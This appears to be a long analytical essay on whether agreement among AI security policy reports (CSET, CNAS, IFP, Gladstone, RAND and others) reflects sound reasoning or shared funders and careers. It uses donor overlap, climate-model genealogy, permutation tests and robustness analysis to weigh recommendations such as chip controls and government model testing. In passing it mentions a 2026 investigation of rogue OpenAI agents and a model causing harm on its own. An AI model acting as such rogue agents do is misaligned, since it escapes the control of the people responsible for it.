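The results are mixed. *Social influence and informational independence* reports that participants in one recent study gave dependent opinions less weight than independent ones, while participants in another gave both the same weight. Pilditch and colleagues found that ordinary reasoners accepted the assumptions that make dependence useful in some cases but did not draw the right conclusions from them. People can therefore misjudge dependent evidence in both directions, by giving too much weight to repeated agreement and too little to disagreement between close associates.

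Children sometimes prefer dependent sources to independent ones. Richardson and Keil, in *Does informational independence always matter*, found that children thought a small group that had discussed a question would be more accurate than ten times as many people who had answered it separately. The children may have been right, since people who talk can correct one another's mistakes. The same preference would favour a report with eight authors from one institute over separate papers by strangers. Whether that is wise depends on whether the eight brought different evidence to the discussion.

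## Measuring how closely the reports are connected

The more closely reports are connected, the more a reader should discount their agreement. No published study has measured these connections for AI security reports, though most of the information needed is public. A researcher could record the connections between each pair of reports, score how often the two make the same recommendations, and check whether closely connected pairs agree more than the rest.

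### What a researcher can record

The useful measure of shared funding is the percentage of each of the two budgets that comes from each common funder, since a list of names doesn't show whether a funder gave $5,000 or $50 million.

To measure career overlap, the researcher can pair every author of one report with every author of the other and count the pairs that share an employer or fellowship. A report with eight authors and one with three make 24 pairs. Dates matter too, because people who worked at CSET in the same year probably heard the same arguments, while people who were there five years apart may never have met. IFP's submission names no authors, so its career score is missing rather than zero.

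Acknowledgements show who read a draft or gave advice. A reviewer listed in two reports may have raised the same objection to both or missed the same mistake in both.

Citations and wording that most reports share should count for little in measuring how closely two reports are connected. If 80 of 100 reports cite the same executive order, citing it doesn't suggest a particular link between any two of them. If only two cite a particular estimate of Chinese chip production, one probably got it from the other or both got it from the same person. Before comparing wording, the researcher should remove phrases that come from the White House notice, such as "America's AI dominance".

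Similar text is a reasonably good sign of common descent. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) compared descriptions of AI models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share them, using a method that gives more weight to rarer terms. Models descended from the same original had more similar descriptions than models paired at random. Descriptions were also more alike between a model and its parent than between a model and its grandparent.

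Combining all these measures into one score at the start would be a mistake. Two reports that cite the same studies may simply share evidence, which reduces the value of their agreement less than a shared outlook does.

### A trial with three donor lists

Donor lists are the easiest place to start. CSET names 28 donors, which come to 22 organisations after leaving out four individuals and families and a government agency, and merging Google's two entries. CSIS's *Foundation and Nonprofit* and *Corporations* lists have 202 entries in total. Eight donors appear on both CSET's and CSIS's lists: Coefficient (under its old name), Google, Apple, Microsoft, Nvidia, and the Hewlett, Rockefeller and Smith Richardson foundations.

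The third list is the *Honor Roll* of Brookings, a large Washington think tank that covers most areas of public policy. Five of CSET's 22 funders are on it: Hewlett, Rockefeller, Microsoft, and the McGovern and Sloan foundations.

All three think tanks report gifts in ranges, so the calculation below uses the lowest amount in each range. The "budget overlap" between two organisations is found by comparing each common donor's share of one organisation's listed total with its share of the other's, then adding up the smaller shares. The overlap is 0% if the organisations have no donors in common and 100% if they get the same proportions from the same donors. For example, Hewlett supplies 5.9% of CSET's listed money and 1.7% of CSIS's, so it adds 1.7 percentage points to their overlap.

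| Measure | CSET and CSIS | CSET and Brookings |
|---|---|---|
| Donors in common | 8 | 5 |
| As a share of CSET's 22 donors | 36% | 23% |
| Share of CSET's money from those donors | 74% | 14% |
| Budget overlap | 4% | About 5% |

In the first three rows, CSIS looks much closer to CSET than Brookings does, but in the last row the difference disappears. Coefficient accounts for 59 of the 74 points in the third row, but its gift to CSIS is in the lowest band, between $5,000 and $49,999, and adds only 0.03 points to the budget overlap. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, three of the eight common donors, together add less than 0.2 points. Most of the overlap comes from Hewlett and Smith Richardson, which critics of the AI safety network rarely mention.

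CSET's top donor band starts at $10 million, but Coefficient gave roughly $95 million. Using the larger figure makes every other donor a smaller part of CSET's budget and lowers the overlap with either think tank to about 2%.

The overlap would be much higher between two organisations that both depend on Coefficient. A think tank that got a fifth of its money from Coefficient would overlap with CSET by at least 20% through that donor alone, five times the figure for CSIS. For a broad institution like CNAS, the AI programme's budget would be more informative than its total budget, but think tanks seldom publish budgets by programme.

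Counting shared names also makes organisations with long donor lists look more closely connected. CSIS and Brookings have more than 30 donors in common, including oil companies and Japanese trading houses. Donations to both from a trading house like Mitsui are no reason to expect them to agree about AI chips.

### What donor lists leave out

These figures are approximate. CSIS's top donation band is "$250,000 and up", and if Hewlett gave CSIS $5 million, the budget overlap between CSIS and CSET would double to 8%. The periods also don't match, since CSIS's *Our Donors* covers October 2024 to September 2025, whereas CSET's list is undated and includes Coefficient, which was not among its donors in 2025. Lists from the same organisation can differ too. Brookings's separate contributor list (2026) includes Google.org, which is not on the Honor Roll.

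Brookings does not let companies or governments give anonymously, but it lets some other donors do so. The anonymous gifts on its Honor Roll come to at least $5.3 million, about a tenth of the total value of the gifts listed if each is counted at the minimum of its band. One anonymous gift is worth $2 million or more. If it came from a large CSET donor that is not otherwise on Brookings' list, the budget overlap between Brookings and CSET would rise from about 5% to about 9%.

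Researchers at the Quincy Institute built the Think Tank Funding Tracker to show such gaps. The institute's *Big Ideas and Big Money* explains that a think tank gets one star each for publishing a donor list, updating it every year, having no anonymous donor of $10,000 or more, and grouping donations into at least four bands by size. Publishing exact amounts instead of bands earns two stars rather than one. CSIS and CNAS have four stars out of five. CSET would get three under the same rules if its annual reports count as updates. It would miss the star for anonymous donors because one gave it at least $15,000.

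The stars measure only disclosure. The Berggruen Institute gets all its money from one donor and is still among the think tanks praised for transparency in the tracker.

Thirty of the 75 think tanks now on the tracker disclose nothing about their funding, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Weapons makers, foreign states lavish $32 million on US think tanks*. The Heritage Foundation doesn't publish its corporate donors, and the American Enterprise Institute publishes none of its donors. A study of funding ties would therefore miss a large part of the field, including much of the political right.

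The Think Tank Funding Tracker also leaves out foundations, so it can't be used to study Coefficient. It covers only funding from foreign governments, the US government and Pentagon contractors, according to its *About* page. It is more useful for studying the ties that critics of Coefficient overlook. According to the tracker, Pentagon contractors have given at least $8.1 million to CNAS and $6.2 million to CSIS since 2019.

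Some money reaches think tanks through intermediaries. CSET's donor list includes a safety fund run by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, and Brookings' includes Founders Pledge, which directs entrepreneurs' donations. A developer that gave to one think tank directly and to another through such a fund would not appear as a shared donor.

Funders' own records can fill some of these gaps. Open Philanthropy's record of its 2020 grant for Paul Scharre's work at CNAS gives the exact sum ($116,744), the subject, and the name of the official who investigated the grant. Unlike a donor list, this links the money to one analyst.

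Advisers are harder to trace than donors. The Quincy Institute recounts that leaked emails showed the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, letting the ambassador of the United Arab Emirates comment on a draft report about Iran. The author accepted some of his smaller changes but kept her main argument. The tracker excludes anything known only from leaks or journalism, so a researcher who relied on it would miss cases like this.

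### The genealogy of climate models

Climate scientists have the same problem with computer models. Research groups around the world simulate the future climate, but they borrow ideas and code from one another, and two models with different names can be nearly the same program. When many models project similar warming, their agreement may therefore be weaker evidence than it seems.

In *Climate model genealogy* (2013), Knutti and colleagues built a family tree of climate models by grouping those that simulated similar patterns of temperature and rainfall. They found that most new models were strongly tied to their predecessors and that some modelling teams exchanged code. They argued that this interdependence "largely goes unnoticed".

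Similar output can be a misleading sign of a connection, however. Kuma, Bender and Jönsson (2022) point out in *Climate model code genealogy and its relation to climate feedbacks and sensitivity* that two models may produce similar results because they share code or because both are close to the truth. They therefore traced the ancestry of 167 models from publications and websites. They also cite an earlier estimate, based on similarities in the models' errors, that 24 models were equivalent to only about eight independent ones.

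Kuma and colleagues then gave less weight to models with many relatives. The Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium (2024) describes two of their schemes. One treats all members of a family alike, so a model in a large family counts for less. The other divides the weight along the branches of the family tree. Suppose model A led to B and C, and C led to D and E. If the weight divides equally at each split, B gets half, and D and E get a quarter each.

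In the newest set of climate models, where the three largest families supplied about 70% of the models, weighting by ancestry lowered the average climate sensitivity (the warming that follows from a doubling of carbon dioxide) by about 0.25°C. It made almost no difference in the previous set. Sensitivity varied widely within the two largest families, partly because each modeling group adjusts borrowed components to fit the rest of its own model. Fellows who trained together can similarly come to differ because of the think tanks that host them.

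The first table compares recommendations from four documents, which can be weighted in the same way. If CSET, CNAS and IFP form one family and Gladstone another, Gladstone gets half the weight and the others get a sixth each. Support for securing model weights then rises from 75% to 83%, and support for domestic computing falls from 50% to 33%. Support for chip controls stays at 100% under any weighting because all four documents recommend them. Weighting helps most where reports disagree, so it helps less with the main question here, which is how much their agreement proves.

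Kuma and colleagues note that allowing one climate model per institute can discard models that differ and still overstate independence when institutes share code. Allowing one vote per think tank would have the same faults. It would give RAND analysts who disagree a single vote between them, and count former CSET colleagues at two organisations as independent.

Abramowitz, Herger and colleagues (2019) add in *Model dependence in multi-model climate ensembles* that models should agree on anything that observations have settled. Independence matters where the evidence allows more than one answer. Likewise, two reports that give the same memory speed for a Chinese chip may both have looked it up correctly. If they make the same guess about when China will produce its own chipmaking machines, a common source is more likely.

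Climate scientists can test their weighting schemes on data that played no part in setting them up, as Abramowitz and colleagues recommend. Such tests have caught real mistakes. In one study, picking models for accuracy alone, without regard to dependence, could produce a worse average than picking them at random. The test is imperfect, since a model that reproduces past climate well may be wrong about future change. Policy researchers have no equivalent test, because nobody can observe how China's AI industry would have developed without export controls. Weights for think-tank reports would therefore rest much more on the judgment of whoever chose them.

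### Shuffling the ties

If reports that share funders or staff agree more than those that don't, the difference could be due to chance. Ordinary significance tests are unsuitable for checking this because the pairs of reports overlap. Eight reports form 28 pairs, and one report that disagrees with the rest lowers agreement in seven of them. A permutation test, or shuffling test, accounts for this overlap.

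1. Calculate the average agreement of tied pairs minus that of untied pairs.
2. Keep each report's recommendations as they are, but give it the ties of another report chosen at random, and calculate the difference again.
3. Repeat this thousands of times, and find how often the shuffled difference is at least as large as the real one.

If that happens in only 1% of shuffles, chance is a poor explanation.

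The four documents show how the test works and why it needs more documents. For each pair, the table gives the number of matching items out of seven, counting anything other than "absent" as support.

| | CSET | CNAS | IFP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gladstone | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| CSET | | 3 | 4 |
| CNAS | | | 6 |

CSET and CNAS, which both received large grants from Coefficient, agree less than any other pair. If partial recommendations count as absent, they still tie for the lowest agreement. If CSET, CNAS and IFP are again treated as one family, pairs within it match on 4.3 items on average, compared with 5 for pairs that include Gladstone.

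That is the opposite of what critics of the network would predict, but it is very weak evidence. CSET and CNAS are one of only six pairs that could have been tied, so even if they had agreed most, chance alone would have produced that result one time in six. Six reports can be split into two equal families in only ten ways, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.10, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Eight reports can be split in 35 ways, which allows a p-value of 0.03, but only if the real families show a bigger difference than every other split.

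The researcher also can't use this small sample to learn whether ties make organisations more likely to support chip controls, the most important recommendation. All four documents support the controls, so every pair matches on that item however the researcher shuffles the ties. The sample would need to include organisations that don't support them.

Other common causes can also produce a false result. For example, national security think tanks hire from the same fellowships, and they write about export controls because that is their job. If the researcher shuffles ties among all kinds of organisation, ties will seem to explain agreement that comes from working on the same subject. Shuffling ties only within each kind, so that national security think tanks swap ties only with each other, reduces this problem, but it doesn't show whether ties led organisations to agree or formed because they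 already agreed.

### The action plan submissions as a larger sample

The responses to the White House's 2025 request would supply many more reports. The 721 submissions from organisations in IFP's database make 259,560 pairs. All the organisations answered the same notice at about the same time, so the notice can't explain why some pairs agree more than others. IFP tagged each AI-extracted recommendation with one or more of 20 topics and recorded the agency it was meant for, if one was named. About 12% were for the Commerce Department. IFP also sorted the organisations into ten types, which would help a researcher shuffle within types.

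The database would need more work before anyone could use it for this purpose. A topic tag such as "export controls" doesn't show which side an organisation took, and so few organisations mentioned the subject that most pairs would match because neither mentioned it. The researcher should therefore count joint support separately from joint silence. The researcher should also measure shared wording in the original submissions, since AI summaries may describe different proposals in the same words. IFP is one of the organisations under study, so someone outside IFP should repeat the extraction and check a random sample by hand.

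Even the number of organisations varies by source. *AI in every home*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, puts it at 755. IFP counts 9,313 of the 10,068 submissions as coming from individuals, which also leaves 755. However, it seems to have set aside another 34, perhaps because they contained no policy ideas. The difference is small, but anyone publishing a result should state which set they used.

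Adding the ties between reports would take the longest, so a team could start with the think tanks, look up their funders and their authors' careers, and leave the hundreds of companies and trade associations for later. If an organization doesn't disclose its funders, the team should leave it out of the funding comparison but keep it in the comparisons of careers and citations.

The closest existing work deals with companies. *Mapping the AI Ecosystem*, by Dinesh, a Georgetown University student, compares AI companies' submissions with the finished action plan and finds close matches, including on faster permits for data centres. Dinesh argues that the matches are no coincidence because the law requires agencies to consider comments. But that duty applies to proposed rules, and the plan was an advisory document. Dinesh also doesn't compare the companies' success with that of other organisations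 that made the same requests.

Chip controls are the exception in Dinesh's results. Google, OpenAI and Meta all wanted looser limits, but the plan called for stronger enforcement, as many think tanks had. IAPP found that the plan went further on export controls than the submissions had, and attributed such departures mainly to the administration's own priorities, so the plan's agreement with the think tanks doesn't show that they persuaded the White House.

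## Testing whether agreement comes from good reasons or from shared ties

Records of grants, careers and citations show which reports might agree because of a tie. To find out whether the tie did produce the agreement, a reader needs other reports that would probably have reached different conclusions if the tie were the cause. Philosophers of science study this problem under the name robustness analysis, and their work suggests which reports to look for.

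### When another agreeing result counts

The biologist Richard Levins made the idea well known in 1966. Every mathematical model of an animal population leaves something out, so a result may come from the model's simplifications rather than from nature. Levins advised biologists to study the same problem with several models that simplify it differently, and to trust the results they all share. He wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies," where the lies are the simplified models.

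Weisberg (2005), in *Robustness Analysis*, works through an example about predators and prey. In the simplest model, the average number of predators divided by the average number of prey is

rb / m

where r is the growth rate of the prey, m is the death rate of the predators, and b is the rate at which predators turn captured prey into offspring. A pesticide that kills both species lowers r and raises m. If r falls from 0.5 to 0.4 and m rises from 0.2 to 0.3, the ratio falls by 47%, so prey become more common relative to predators. The same thing happens in more realistic models, for instance when the land can support only so many prey. Other features of the simple model, such as its endless regular cycles, disappear after a small change.

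The philosopher William Wimsatt used probabilities to explain the appeal of agreement between methods. If each method fails with probability p, and the failures are independent, all n methods fail with probability pⁿ. Five independent think tanks that each endorse a bad measure 40% of the time would all endorse it only about 1% of the time. But Wimsatt also warned of "illusory robustness", which arises when people assume independence on too little evidence. Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen (2023) take up the phrase in *Robustness analysis*.

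Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that agreement between models guarantees a true result only if we know that at least one of the models is true. If all are false, they may share an error. Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, stood by his claim that support from several models makes an inference more reliable, and complained that his critics had turned a working practice into formal logic. Weisberg's answer is more useful to readers of policy reports. He treats the robust result as a conditional statement: if predators and prey limit each other in a certain way, a general pesticide helps the prey. Someone still has to check whether a real population meets the condition.

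Most arguments for chip controls have the same form: if advanced AI needs a great deal of computing power, and China can't make enough good chips, then controls will slow Chinese developers. Ten reports that keep both assumptions and vary the details support this conditional claim, but they don't show that the assumptions are true.

Schupbach's *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* (2018) argued that we should judge agreeing results by whether each new test eliminates an explanation that earlier tests left open, rather than by whether the tests are independent. Its main example begins in 1827, when the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains jiggling in water. Brown tried pollen from other plants, in case the grains' unusual shape was the cause, and then powdered minerals, in case the cause was a vital force in living matter. The particles still moved. These experiments were nearly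 identical, and many of them could have misled for the same reasons, but each one added support by ruling out another explanation. Eventually the physicist Jean Perrin could conclude that movements inside the liquid were the cause.

The method can also show that a finding is false. Early electron microscope images showed bag-shaped structures, called mesosomes, inside bacteria. They appeared only when biologists prepared the sample in certain ways, which showed that the preparation had created them. A recommendation that appeared only in reports with the same funder would deserve similar suspicion.

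Schupbach measures how well a hypothesis h explains a piece of evidence e with a formula that he and Jan Sprenger published in 2011:

[P(h given e) − P(h given not e)] / [P(h given e) + P(h given not e)]

The score runs from −1 to 1, and it reaches 1 when h makes e certain. Ideally, the favoured hypothesis makes the new agreement almost certain and its rival makes it almost impossible, but policy reports rarely come close to this. Suppose again that a think tank endorses 80% of sound measures and 40% of unsound ones. If a measure is equally likely to be sound or unsound before the endorsement, the hypothesis that it is sound scores only 0.45 as an explanation of the endorsement.

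Even so, the source of the next report matters a great deal. In the earlier example with a 20% chance of a shared outlook, eight unanimous endorsements had a likelihood ratio of 1.7. A ninth endorsement from the same group lowers it to 1.5, while one from an author whom the outlook could not have influenced raises it to 3.3.

### Five explanations of agreement

| Why the reports might agree | What would count against it |
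|---|---|
| The measure is sound | A capable analyst examines the measure and rejects it |
| The authors share evidence | An author reaches the same answer from different data |
| The authors share ties | An author with no common funder, training or employer makes the same recommendation |
| They write for the same officials | An author recommends the measure to a different government |
| The measure is too cheap or vague to oppose | An author states its costs and conditions and still recommends it |

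Several of these explanations can be true at once. On Schupbach's account, two compatible explanations still compete if accepting one leaves the other with nothing to explain. Ruling out a common funder therefore does not show that the measure is sound, because the same studies or the same audience might explain the agreement equally well.

The audience explains only part of the agreement on chip controls, since the Gladstone authors had advised an earlier administration. Vagueness is harder to rule out as an explanation. *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi, 2025) compares six possible strategies and ends with several "no-regret" steps that could serve as a foundation. Authors who disagree about strategy can all support such steps, because the steps are wise or because they commit nobody to much. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy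 Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes these debates as polarised, so two reports can list the same measure while their authors want different things from it.

The philosopher Margherita Harris points out in *Robustness Reexamined* (2025) that an event explains a newspaper's report of it only if the newspaper's reporting is reliable. Likewise, the soundness of a measure explains a recommendation only if the author can tell sound measures from unsound ones. Readers therefore have to examine an author's reasoning as well as the author's ties.

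### Disagreement inside the network

The clearest public dispute between organisations with a common funder concerns deterrence. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) sets out a plan called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If a state sought sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might secretly corrupt a training run or, at the extreme, attack the data centres.

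Three RAND researchers published a critical commentary on 13 March 2025 (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*). Mazarr later restated the case in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, arguing that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites on the other's territory without nuclear weapons. He added that neither would know enough about its rival's progress to justify starting a war, since there is no obvious threshold for striking. Rehman and colleagues also feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror" and doubted that the threat would deter anyone, because a state that halts its own programme loses about as much as one whose programme a rival destroys.

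Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, replied that most of these dangers come from the race itself, and that states will be tempted to sabotage each other whether or not anyone adopts the plan. They did name a threshold, AI systems that carry out AI research with full autonomy, but denied that deterrence needs an exact line. For example, American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive the attack would have to be.

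The two sides disagree mainly about speed. Hendrycks and Khoja think that automated research could give one country superintelligence within months or years and leave the rest far behind. Mazarr expects many small steps, with fast progress in some fields and slow progress in others. He wants Washington to promise not to attack China's AI programme and to seek the same promise in return. He also wants it to gather better intelligence, keep investing and, above all, make American society and its data centres harder to damage. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also puts resilience ahead of winning the race.

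A shared funder didn't produce one view here. Before March 2025, Open Philanthropy had given about $11 million to the Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs, and at least $18 million to RAND. But the dispute is weaker evidence about the recurring recommendations than about deterrence, because the RAND critics attacked the threat of sabotage, which hardly anyone else in the sample recommends. Mazarr mentions that the strategy also aims to stop advanced chips from spreading, but doesn't argue against that part. The three RAND replies also have overlapping authors, since Mazarr and Mueller both worked on the first one, so they shouldn't count as separate refutations.

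Other cases suggest that funders tolerate dissent. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, a guest article published in the online magazine AI Frontiers in August 2025, argues that states can't watch each other's progress as reliably as the deterrence plan requires. Hendrycks edits the magazine, and his centre pays for it. At RAND, philanthropic gifts helped pay for *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race*, which rejects the picture of a sprint to AGI and prefers a "marathon" to spread AI through the economy. This is consistent with RAND's statement, printed in the volume edited by Kreps and colleagues, that donors have no influence over its findings.

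Policy on model weights is a more direct test of a funder's influence. Muehlhauser wanted the government to control exports of frontier models, but CSET encourages developers to publish model weights. If a grantee disagrees with its funder on one contested measure, readers have some reason to trust it when the two agree on another.

### Support from outside

An outsider's support counts most when the outsider shares none of the others' ties, evidence or readers, but few organisations that write about AI and security meet that condition.

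The Foundation for American Innovation has ties to the network, although its place on the political right makes it look like a promising independent source. It recruits with Horizon. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Center for AI Safety* also lists a $189,000 general support grant to the foundation in July 2023 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which the Center for AI Safety also received money. A grant of that size is unlikely to determine the foundation's position, and it didn't come from Coefficient. The Heritage Foundation's independence is also hard to establish, because it has hosted Horizon fellows and doesn't publish its corporate donors.

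A suspected tie makes outside support weaker evidence, but the support still counts. In the example above, a ninth endorsement from a true outsider raised the likelihood ratio to 3.3. If there is a 30% chance that the apparent outsider would have shared the group's outlook, the ratio rises only to 2.4.

The same check applies to critics. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* reviews the premises of the deterrence plan, beginning with whether China would expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. Its author stresses that the size of the gap between the two countries matters more than which one reaches superintelligence first, which supports Mazarr's side. IAPS is an AI policy institute, so readers should look up its funders and its staff's former employers before counting it as an independent source.

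Groups outside the sample are divided on chip controls. The Center for Data Innovation asked the White House for a less restrictive approach, and Google, OpenAI and Meta all wanted looser limits, though the companies have a commercial interest in the outcome. This division doesn't show that the controls are unsound, but it does show that the sample is unanimous partly because of who is in it.

The European Union's AI Act is better outside evidence on testing. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, protect them against cyberattack and report serious incidents. The legislators who wrote it weren't answering the White House's questions and had no stake in American dominance. The match is only partial, because the Act puts the main duty on developers, whereas the American reports recommend that a government body do the testing. Groups worried about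 catastrophic risk also lobbied on the Act, so it isn't completely independent of the American debate.

Chinese opinion is more relevant to deterrence than to the recurring recommendations. Mazarr writes that, according to most reports, Chinese experts don't see a moment of profound disadvantage approaching and think that using AI matters as much as having the best model. If that is right, China, one of the two powers in the plan, doesn't yet feel the fear the plan depends on. But Mazarr is an American analyst summarizing other people's reports, and Chinese officials may not say in public what worries them most.

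### What happened when a grant ended

If a funder's money sustains support for a recommendation, that support should weaken when the money stops. The Center for AI Safety is the best available case for testing this. It received $5.16 million in November 2022, according to Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)*, and Open Philanthropy recommended another $4,025,729 the following April. The third grant, of $1,866,559, was an "exit grant" to cover about one year of operations (Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — Exit Grant (October 2023)*).

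Grantable's *Center for AI Safety Inc* lists $13.0 million in grants to the centre from all sources in filings for 2023 and 2024. The first two Open Philanthropy grants, which Good Ventures paid, account for $9.2 million of that, or 71%.

The exit grant would have lasted until about October 2024. Five months later, Hendrycks and his co-authors published their strategy, and the Center for AI Safety's advocacy arm urged policymakers to act on it. The centre summed up the strategy as deterrence, nonproliferation and competition. The deterrence relies on threats of sabotage, which are not on Muehlhauser's 2023 list. The centre also disagreed with CSET and IFP about what the AI Safety Institute should do. On both points, the centre had either moved away from the views of its former funder's other grantees or never shared them.

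The centre had not moved away from Muehlhauser's list on chips. It wanted location checks on advanced chips, and the list included chip security features. Whatever first led the centre to support such measures, it didn't need Open Philanthropy's money to keep supporting them.

One organisation can't show whether agreement comes from good reasons or from shared ties, because too much else changed in the same months. Trump replaced Biden, and Schmidt and Wang joined Hendrycks as co-authors. The funder may also have withdrawn because the centre's views were already changing.

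A fairer test would follow several organisations that lost a grant, and several similar ones that kept theirs, through the same change of administration. Suppose 3 of 10 that lost their grants stopped recommending security requirements, and so did 2 of 10 that kept theirs. Losing the grant would then explain only about one of the three changes in the first group, and with so few organisations even that could be chance. A reader who saw only the first group might attribute all three to the lost money.

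CSET still recommended chip controls and research on evaluation in 2025, when Open Philanthropy was no longer among its listed donors. This is only a partial comparison because CSET may still have been spending earlier grants. Its submissions over the next few years will be better evidence.

### Reasons and results

Readers need to know less about an author when they can check the argument themselves. For example, the licence exception stated how many chips each firm could buy, so readers can check the arithmetic behind IFP's warning about shell companies by multiplying that limit by the number of companies. A reader who distrusts IFP can accept the result and still ask whether smugglers could run sixty companies without anyone noticing.

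The Trump administration withdrew the January 2025 rule that contained the exception, so nobody will learn how much smugglers would have used it. Neither the withdrawal nor the administration's preference for strict enforcement is evidence for or against IFP's reasoning.

Government testing of models' ability to break into computer networks is easier to judge. An agency can give a model a set of practice networks, count how many it breaks into, and publish the method so that another team can repeat the test. If the agency reports that a model broke into 6 of 20 networks and a second team finds 7, a shared funder hardly matters, provided both teams publish enough detail for a sceptic to run the test too.

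Even a repeatable test is worth running only if its result changes what somebody does. For example, a developer might delay a release, or the owners of real networks might repair a weakness before criminals find it. Supporters of government testing should be able to name decisions it changed, and critics can fairly ask them to.

A nonprofit's 2026 investigation of rogue OpenAI agents strengthens the case for outside examination of AI systems. It doesn't show that a government agency must do this work, since a private body did it. But private scrutiny depends on donors, which is a reason for the government to employ some testers.

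Authors can also help by making predictions that could turn out to be wrong. Mazarr wrote that the first of a long chain of AI-enabled threats to the United States might appear within several months, either from people misusing AI or from a model causing harm on its own. Anyone can compare that with what happened. A call for the government to be "prepared" can't turn out to be wrong, so later events can't count in its author's favor either.

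### The opponents' donors

Groups that oppose AI regulation share donors too. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million that AI companies, executives and investors gave to political groups before the 2026 midterm elections. Some of it went to super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on elections, and some to groups that don't disclose their donors. The Campaign Legal Center wants much tighter limits on such spending.

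Only part of the sum is opponents' money, because Anthropic is one of the donors. News Times' *AI giants are funding ad wars in races across the country* (2026) describes two rival networks of super PACs, one linked to Anthropic and the other to OpenAI. The main anti-regulation network, Leading the Future, had raised over $125 million by May 2026 from a handful of investors, including leaders of OpenAI and Palantir, according to Campaign Legal Center's *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026). That is not far below the $143 million in documented grants that CSET, RAND and CNAS received from Coefficient over more than six years, though super PACs mostly pay for advertising and think tanks mostly pay researchers.

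Shared ties also affect the opponents' policy advice. The Digital First Project, which describes its policies as "market-friendly", sent a comment on the AI Action Plan. Transformer's *The tech non-profit sending most of its money to the consultancy* found that the Digital First Project is a project of the nonprofit American Resolve and has no legal existence of its own. An executive of the Republican consulting firm Targeted Victory set up American Resolve in 2022. In its first two years, American Resolve spent $665,878, of which $544,443 (82%) went to Targeted Victory.

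The project's director, Nathan Leamer, also runs Build American AI, an offshoot of Leading the Future that campaigns for federal rather than state regulation, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025). A co-founder of Targeted Victory helps run Leading the Future. Counting these three groups as three separate objections to state AI laws would be the same mistake as counting RAND's paper, testimony and newsletter as three sources.

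Leamer responded to Transformer's article by pointing to Transformer's funding from Open Philanthropy and accusing Transformer's backers of an "ideological crusade". The funding is real and is a reason to check the article. But the article's main evidence comes from public tax filings, and Leamer confirmed that Digital First is part of American Resolve.

The Washington Post reported in 2022 that Meta had hired Targeted Victory to turn the public against TikTok. In early 2023, Digital First ran advertisements against TikTok. The timing fits a client influencing the group, but it is weak evidence because many American politicians were attacking TikTok then without any help from Meta.

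The opponents disagree among themselves less than the industry as a whole does. OpenAI's leaders and Anthropic have paid for opposing campaigns, so people with a common interest in selling AI can still disagree about regulation. The opponents' best argument is that one federal rule would cost companies less to follow than fifty state ones, and the merit of that argument doesn't depend on who funds the opponents. A reader can compare the state laws, estimate the cost of meeting them, and judge whether the proposed federal rule would protect people as well as the state laws do.

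### Government testing gains support

Agreement on government testing of frontier models looks more credible after these checks, because both sides in the deterrence dispute need something like such testing. Hendrycks and Khoja want rivals to act when AI systems begin to do AI research on their own, which requires somebody who can recognise when that happens. Mazarr wants the government to detect misuse and loss of control early, and to know which abilities are advancing fastest.

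Harris argues that Schupbach's method fails when models make incompatible assumptions, because the models can't all be adequate guides to the same world. This objection may apply here. One side assumes a sudden leap to superintelligence and the other assumes many small steps, so at least one of them is reasoning from a false assumption.

Orzack and Sober accepted that agreement between models guarantees a true result when we know that at least one of the models is true. Superintelligence, if it arrives at all, will presumably arrive either fairly suddenly or fairly gradually, so if each side is right about what its own scenario requires, the government needs to know what AI models can do in both cases.

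The other evidence is mixed but mostly suggests that the agreement comes from good reasons. European legislators imposed a related duty for their own reasons, and CSET asked for better evaluation in a year when Open Philanthropy wasn't among its listed donors. The Center for AI Safety is an exception, since it wanted the institute that tests models to take on export enforcement. It matters more that other laboratories can repeat the tests.

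The evidence favours a fairly narrow proposal, a public body that measures what models can do. It doesn't show whether Congress should also give that body the licensing powers that the Gladstone authors wanted.

### Chip export controls lose some

Every group in the table supports chip controls, and funding explains little of that support. Muehlhauser was lukewarm about the controls, and both CSET and the Center for AI Safety kept supporting them after Open Philanthropy's gifts had stopped or dwindled. This is good reason to reject the idea that one donor bought the consensus.

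Career moves explain more of the agreement, because people who had argued for controls often took the argument with them to new organisations. Supporters also want the controls for different purposes, so they agree less than grouping them under one heading suggests. Support is patchier outside the network, and some of the conservatives who might have counted as independent supporters have trained or recruited with Horizon.

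The reports' shared reasoning weakens their agreement as evidence even more. Readers can check IFP's arithmetic about shell companies, but the overall case for controls depends on the two conditions about computing power and Chinese chipmaking, which most of the reports take for granted. Their agreement is good evidence that controls would work under those conditions, but poor evidence that the conditions will last. Gladstone expected better algorithms to weaken the controls eventually and recommended them anyway, so its support adds more evidence than that of another author who never raised the possibility. Support from an economist who expected China to catch up in chipmaking within a few years, and still judged the controls worthwhile, would add even more.
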